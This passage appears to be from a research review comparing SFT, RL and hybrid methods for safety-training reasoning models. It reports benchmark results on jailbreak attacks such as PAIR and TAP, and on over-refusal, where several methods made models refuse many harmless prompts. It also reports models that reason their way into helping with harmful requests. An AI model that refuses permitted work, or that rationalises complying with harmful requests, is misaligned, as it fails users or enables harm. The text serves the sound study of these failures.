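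Over-refusal is also easy to misread. On XSTest, RL made both models more willing to answer harmless questions. But on the disguised harmless prompts, the Qwen model refused 4 of 250 after SFT and 28 after RL. Some of its resistance to jailbreaks may therefore come from refusing prompts that look like jailbreaks, even though the reward penalized refusing harmless ones.

Cao and colleagues also report that 500 SFT examples work nearly as well as the full dataset. For the Qwen model, the average safety score was 0.89 with 500 examples and 0.94 with the full dataset. To save time, they ran that experiment only on plain requests and three attacks that don't adapt to the model being tested. The model trained on the full dataset did well on most of these tests, but, scored by the same judge, it resisted only 71.9% of adaptive PAIR attacks and 85.6% of TAP attacks. They report no PAIR or TAP results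 for the model trained on 500 examples.

SFT on a small dataset may still work against adaptive attacks. The Tsinghua study trained on 1,100 examples and got good results on tests that included PAIR, though its harmful examples were themselves jailbreaks. The STAR-1 team tested only on fixed prompts.

Saturation does not explain every result, either. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, RL's largest lead over SFT was on plain StrongREJECT requests, the easiest test they used, because their SFT models scored far below the maximum. The quality of the SFT baseline makes a large difference. After training on STAR-1, the 8-billion-parameter R1 Llama model was safe on 77.0% of StrongREJECT prompts in Peng and colleagues' tests, but Chen and colleagues report 96.5%. This gap between two runs of the same method, with different judges and training settings, is about as large as many of the reported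 differences between SFT and RL.

A saturated test can also hide differences between two kinds of RL. For the Qwen model, RECAP and plain RL both scored 99.0% on StrongREJECT but differed by 14 points on WildJailbreak and by 18 when the reasoning began badly. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes another weakness that standard tests can miss. After either SFT or RL, safety may collapse when the prompt template changes, partly because models learn to rely on superficial features of format and wording.

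### Using both stages

Most of these experiments compare SFT and RL as alternatives, whereas deliberative alignment uses one after the other. A closer analogue is *RePolicy* (2026), which trains a guard model to choose the relevant safety policy and judge an AI agent's behaviour by it. SFT raised the model's F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, from 58.5 to 87.0, and RL with GRPO then added 1.2 points. SFT alone produced 96% of the total gain. RL raised scores on five of the six benchmarks but lowered the sixth from 72.2 to 62.8. The 1.2 points measure only what RL adds after SFT, because any improvement that either stage could have made is credited to SFT, which came first. A guard model that classifies behaviour also has less to gain from RL than a model that must write its own answers.

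Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, combines SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage. It adds an SFT term to GRPO on harmful prompts, so the model still has a safe response to learn from when all of its own are unsafe. It also concentrates on the responses with the largest differences in reward and uses separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. Each table cell gives the share of harmful responses on WildJailbreak, then over-refusal on XSTest.

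| Model | Original | SFT on STAR-1 | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.0% / 0.8% | 35.2% / 6.8% | 34.5% / 0.8% | 2.4% / 1.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.4% / 0.4% | 29.3% / 6.8% | 30.1% / 2.0% | 2.0% / 1.2% |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 53.2% / 1.2% | 48.8% / 2.4% | 36.5% / 6.4% | 16.8% / 0.4% |
| R1 Llama 8B | 49.7% / 0.4% | 17.6% / 12.0% | 12.4% / 25.6% | 3.1% / 0.4% |

Plain GRPO did about as well as STAR-1 on the Qwen3 models and better on the R1 models, but it made the Llama model refuse a quarter of XSTest's safe questions. It also raised the smaller Qwen3 model's rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 8.3% to 32.0%. Beacon was far safer than either GRPO or STAR-1 on WildJailbreak and caused little over-refusal.

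Beacon's gains can't all be attributed to the SFT term, because Beacon also changes the rewards and how responses are selected. Similar results don't always require RL. ThinkSafe, which uses SFT on the model's own filtered responses, reduced harmful responses on WildJailbreak to about 7% for both Qwen3 models. On the R1 Llama model, however, the rate after ThinkSafe was 21.2%, compared with 12.4% for plain GRPO.

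## Benign examples, data selection and the teacher model as rival explanations

All 1,000 prompts in STAR-1 are harmful, so training on them gives a model no practice in answering requests that only look harmful. The written policies contain exceptions, such as historical and factual information in the violence policy and academic discussion of hate speech in the harassment policy. But Wang and colleagues left out requests whose harmfulness people might dispute, so few if any examples show when an exception applies. Over-refusal after this training may therefore depend less on the reasoning or the rules than on which prompts went into the data. Results may also depend on which model writes the training examples and which model learns from them.

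### Adding harmless look-alikes to STAR-1

To reduce over-refusal, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording. For example, a request for help emailing a virus to a boss became a request for help sending the boss a link with computer security tips. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote reasoning and an answer for each new request. GPT-4o scored the results, and the team kept the 915 with full marks for safety, reasoning and willingness to answer. They trained two R1 models on the original 1,000 examples plus 100, 500 or all 915 of the harmless ones.

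On XSTest's safe questions, they counted a partial refusal as half an answer:

$$\text{share answered} = \frac{N_{\text{full compliance}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{partial refusal}}}{N}$$

Adding the harmless examples raised this share from 68.9% to 78.1%, averaged over the two models, which removed about 30% of the over-refusal. But the average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. The average score on mathematics, science and coding rose from 56.3% to 57.2%.

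The 1,000 examples of reasoning about policy stayed the same throughout, so the change must come from the added data, though it is less clear which feature of that data was responsible. Adding 915 examples also nearly doubles the number of training updates, from 40 to about 75 at the same batch size, and the new examples contain long reasoning too. In the one example the paper prints, the reasoning plans an email to a boss without citing any policy. Teaching a model to refuse less may therefore not require more policy text.

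The models could have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or they could simply have become more willing to answer. A measure from signal detection theory, called $d'$, helps separate the two:

$$d' = z(\text{refusal rate, harmful prompts}) - z(\text{refusal rate, harmless prompts})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a model only grows more cautious, both terms rise together and $d'$ stays the same, but if it gets better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, $d'$ rises.

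If every safe response counts as a refusal, the STAR-1 models had a $d'$ of about 2.05 before the harmless examples were added and 2.07 after. The calculation is rough, since a safe response need not be a refusal and the bell curves that $d'$ assumes may not fit the data. Still, it suggests the harmless examples made the models less cautious about both harmful and harmless requests without making them noticeably better at telling the two apart.

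A change in the data mix can shift over-refusal by nine points even when the policy reasoning is kept. The ambiguous prompts in TARS's training mix also reduced refusals. SafeChain's harmless prompts could easily account for the 4.8-point gap in XSTest refusals between Lee and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter STAR-1 and SafeChain models, so that gap isn't reliable evidence about policy reasoning. Before crediting the reasoning or the specification with lower over-refusal, a reader should check that both versions trained on the same number of harmless prompts and that those prompts resembled harmful ones equally closely.

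### Six training methods on harder prompts

Ri and colleagues tested six existing training methods, including STAR-1 and ThinkSafe, on the same four reasoning models and difficult prompts as in their experiments on thinking. R1-ACT, an earlier method from In and colleagues, trains on 959 harmful requests with short reasoning that ends once the request is identified as harmful. SafeKey builds on STAR-1 and adds training objectives that focus on the sentence in the reasoning where the model recognizes a danger. RAPO uses SFT, then RL that rewards safety reasoning whose length and detail match the risk of the prompt. STAIR follows SFT with three rounds of preference training on responses that the model finds by searching through alternatives.

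Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, the over-refusal rate and, in brackets, the $d'$ calculated from them. With roughly 2,500 prompts of each kind, a change in $d'$ of less than about 0.1 could be due to chance.

| Added training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% (0.43) | 47.3% / 38.5% (0.36) | 26.5% / 44.9% (0.76) |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% (0.34) | 35.8% / 45.3% (0.48) | 71.7% / 14.8% (0.47) |
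| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% (0.42) | 52.7% / 33.5% (0.36) | 71.0% / 19.4% (0.31) |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% (0.13) | 53.5% / 39.2% (0.19) | 54.6% / 46.7% (−0.03) |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% (0.63) | 40.8% / 40.8% (0.47) | 18.8% / 52.3% (0.83) |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% (0.78) | 55.4% / 53.4% (−0.22) | 44.0% / 67.5% (−0.30) |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% (0.02) | 47.5% / 38.8% (0.35) | 26.4% / 68.6% (0.15) |

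On the fourth model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, every method raised over-refusal, from 21.2% to between 27.7% and 49.9%. RAPO reached the upper end of that range while cutting attack success from 70.6% to 17.7%. Over-refusal rose in 21 of the 24 combinations of method and model. In the other three, the model complied with more harmful requests, so no combination improved both outcomes.

Ri and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly move models along the trade-off, usually towards refusing more. For example, STAR-1 raised Qwen3's refusal rate by 46 points on harmful prompts and almost 40 points on harmless ones, while $d'$ fell slightly. Measuring only attack success would have made this look like a large gain in safety.

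The conclusion is a little too pessimistic about ThinkSafe and RAPO, which made Qwen3 clearly better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. RAPO made Phi and GPT-OSS worse at this, and after training both refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. ThinkSafe, which doesn't use a detailed specification, is the only method that raised $d'$ on all three models in the table, although the gain on GPT-OSS is small enough to be chance.

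The data mix may also explain the difference between SafeKey and STAR-1. SafeKey's training set has 1,915 examples, the same number as STAR-1 combined with its 915 harmless look-alikes. On Qwen3 and Phi, SafeKey refused fewer harmless prompts than STAR-1 and complied with more harmful ones, as one would expect from adding harmless examples. The comparison therefore doesn't show that SafeKey's extra training objectives had any effect.

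Harmless examples don't guarantee low over-refusal. Half the prompts in RAPO's RL stage came from STAR-1's harmless set, yet over-refusal rose by 15 to 29 points. More than half of ThinkSafe's prompts are harmless, and over-refusal on Qwen3-8B still rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, a smaller Qwen3 model trained with ThinkSafe refused only 2.0% of XSTest's safe questions, so an easy benchmark can miss most over-refusal.

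The share of harmless prompts can't explain the results for GPT-OSS. OpenAI had already trained this model with deliberative alignment, and further training on STAR-1's harmful prompts raised its compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7%. The new examples seem to have disrupted its existing safety training, perhaps because R1's reasoning differs so much from its own. ThinkSafe, which uses the model's own reasoning, did not have this effect. But ThinkSafe also uses LoRA instead of retraining the whole model, so the source of the reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

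These runs also differ from the original methods. Ri and colleagues trained on STAR-1 with batches of 256 to 640 examples, while the original study used 128, so their models received at most about 20 updates instead of 40.

They also tested methods that need no training, including one that starts the model's thinking with the sentence "Let's think about safety first". On Olmo, this cut attack success to 30.7% and raised over-refusal to 49.1%. Training the same model on STAR-1 produced rates of 39.2% and 49.8%. On Olmo, one sentence without any rules was thus at least as effective as 1,000 examples of reasoning about policy, but on Qwen3 it only lowered attack success to 68.2%. Even so, a method said to teach deliberation should at least beat this baseline on the same model.

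If the training worked by teaching deliberation, the models' reasoning should change their final answers more often. Ri and colleagues counted the changes of direction in the CoT that significantly shifted the final answer and found no consistent increase. Training on a model's own reasoning reduced their number, while training on reasoning from other models left it roughly the same.

### The model that writes the reasoning

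Most open versions of deliberative alignment have a stronger reasoning model, the teacher, write examples for a weaker student. Pathmanathan and Huang tested how much the choice of teacher matters, using seven teachers and six students. Every teacher received the relevant policies and the same prompts, drawn from the pool of about 41,000 used to build STAR-1.

The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak after SFT for five students and six of the teachers, all of them versions of R1.

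| Student | Untrained | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 48.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 15.4% | 13.7% |
| Llama 1B | 18.7% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 11.0% | 44.1% | 25.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.1% | 26.4% | 21.9% | 26.5% | 20.8% | 24.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 24.8% | 20.0% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 25.1% | 35.5% | 28.6% |
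| Qwen 14B | 35.4% | 22.2% | 17.8% | 9.8% | 15.4% | 21.0% | 19.3% |

The Llama student's attack success rate was 11.0% with one teacher and 47.3% with another, and five of the six teachers left it less safe than before training. All of these runs used reasoning and a written specification, so having both doesn't ensure that a student becomes safer.

Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students were not safer. Averaged over all six students, including a small Gemma model, attack success was about 20% to 21% with the three smallest teachers and 23% to 25% with the three largest. The best teacher also varied from student to student. Sharing a model family doesn't explain the pattern, because the best and worst teachers for the Llama student were both Llama models.

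Some of the apparent safety may result from lost ability. With the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the 7-billion-parameter student had its lowest attack success rate, 20.0%, but solved only 24.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. With the 32-billion-parameter teacher, it solved 76.7% and had an attack success rate of 35.5%. A student that can no longer reason well may give useless answers to harmful requests, and a judge may label those answers safe. A low attack success rate therefore can't be credited to better reasoning about policy without also checking general ability. Pathmanathan and Huang measured mathematics and general knowledge but did not include an over-refusal benchmark.

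A teacher's apparent quality can also depend on the attack. Training with the 70-billion-parameter teacher slightly raised the 7-billion-parameter student's attack success rate on WildJailbreak, from 24.8% to 28.6%, but lowered it under PAIR from 68% to 18%.

The choice of teacher matters most when comparing datasets that different teachers wrote, such as STAR-1 and SafeChain. On some students, changing the teacher alone could produce a gap as large as the 13.4-point lead of STAR-1's medium-score examples. An ablation of the specification should have one teacher answer the same prompts with and without the rules, then repeat the test with a second teacher. Wang, Qin and colleagues came close to this design when they tested extra guidelines with three teachers.

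### What the student already knew

A student brings its own habits to the training. To find out whether these explain the failures that remain, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each trained student with the same model before training. For a prompt and response of $L$ tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' predictions for the next token:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\big)$$

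Here $t_{<l}$ is the text before token $l$. The difference tended to be smaller for unsafe responses. The two models' internal representations of the last token separated safe and unsafe responses more clearly, and were again more alike for unsafe ones. Many unsafe responses still contained reasoning about safety. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the student had learned to reason like its teacher but kept some of its old behaviour.

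This finding led to a selection method in which the student writes eight responses and the method picks the one whose representation is least like the original model's. On average, this lowered attack success by 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT, relative to taking a single response. After RL, the reductions were 35% and 48%. The same procedure made almost no difference for ordinary instruction-tuned models compared with their pretrained versions, which suggests that the problem arises when a model learns to reason from a teacher.

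Another possible explanation is that the method favours refusal in general. It chooses the responses least like the original model's. Because the safety training prompts were all in harmful categories, these are probably the responses most like the training examples, which are mostly refusals. The method also reduced scores on mathematics and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%. A test on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would show whether it raises over-refusal too.

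A student may also have earlier safety training that a few examples can restore. Before they learned to reason, the models in *Self-Jailbreaking* complied with fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's harmful prompts. After training on harmless mathematics, science or coding problems, they complied with 60% to 95%. When asked directly, the models tested for this still classified 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe. In their CoTs, however, they often justified helping, for instance by assuming that someone asking how to steal credit card data was a security professional.

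To fix this, the researchers retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on the original 1,000 reasoning problems with some STAR-1 examples mixed in. Fifty examples were enough for the model to refuse over 95% of harmful requests on the safety benchmarks without losing reasoning ability.

Fifty examples across eight policies is about six per policy, which is very few for learning a detailed specification. They seem more likely to have restored a tendency to refuse that the chat model already had. The model's reasoning supports this, since about 37% of its safe responses still contained an attempt to justify helping. The researchers attribute the safe outcomes to a general fall in compliance, which they measured in the model's internal activations. In those cases the model refused despite its reasoning, which is not how deliberative alignment is supposed to work.

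The main results cover attack success and reasoning ability, so they don't show whether over-refusal rose as compliance fell. Researchers would need to compare these 50 examples with 50 bare refusals to show that the reasoning lowered compliance, and with 50 examples of equally careful reasoning that cites no policy to show that the specification did.

Earlier safety training may also help explain why removing the reasoning from STAR-1 hurt the R1 models but not the instruction-tuned ones, which were much safer to begin with. According to Pathmanathan and Huang's list of model origins, the three R1 models in that ablation came from base or mathematics models rather than from safety-trained chat models. An ablation on a student that already had safety training could make both the reasoning and the specification look unnecessary, even if a student without that training would need one or the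 other. The student's score before fine-tuning, and results from students with different amounts of earlier safety training, would help readers check for this.

### Choosing prompts by failure

Datasets also differ in how they select prompts. SafeChain requires five safe responses to each prompt, which removes many prompts that are difficult for the teacher. UnsafeChain, another open safety dataset, does nearly the opposite by starting from unsafe completions and correcting them, so the model trains on cases where a model has already failed.

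If a model trained on UnsafeChain turned out safer than one trained on SafeChain, UnsafeChain's harder prompts could be the reason, even if the reasoning in the two datasets were equally good. Selection had a measurable effect in EASE, which worked less well when Shi and colleagues chose its reasoning examples at random instead of from the small model's failures. STAR-1 also selects examples, using a score filter, and this may contribute to its results.

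Correcting a completion can also change several things at once, because a safe correction may add reasoning, cite a rule or simply replace the harmful answer with a refusal. A useful control would train one model on UnsafeChain's full corrections and another on short refusals to the same prompts. If the two performed equally well on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that look harmful, the gain would come from the choice of prompts rather than from the reasoning or the specification.
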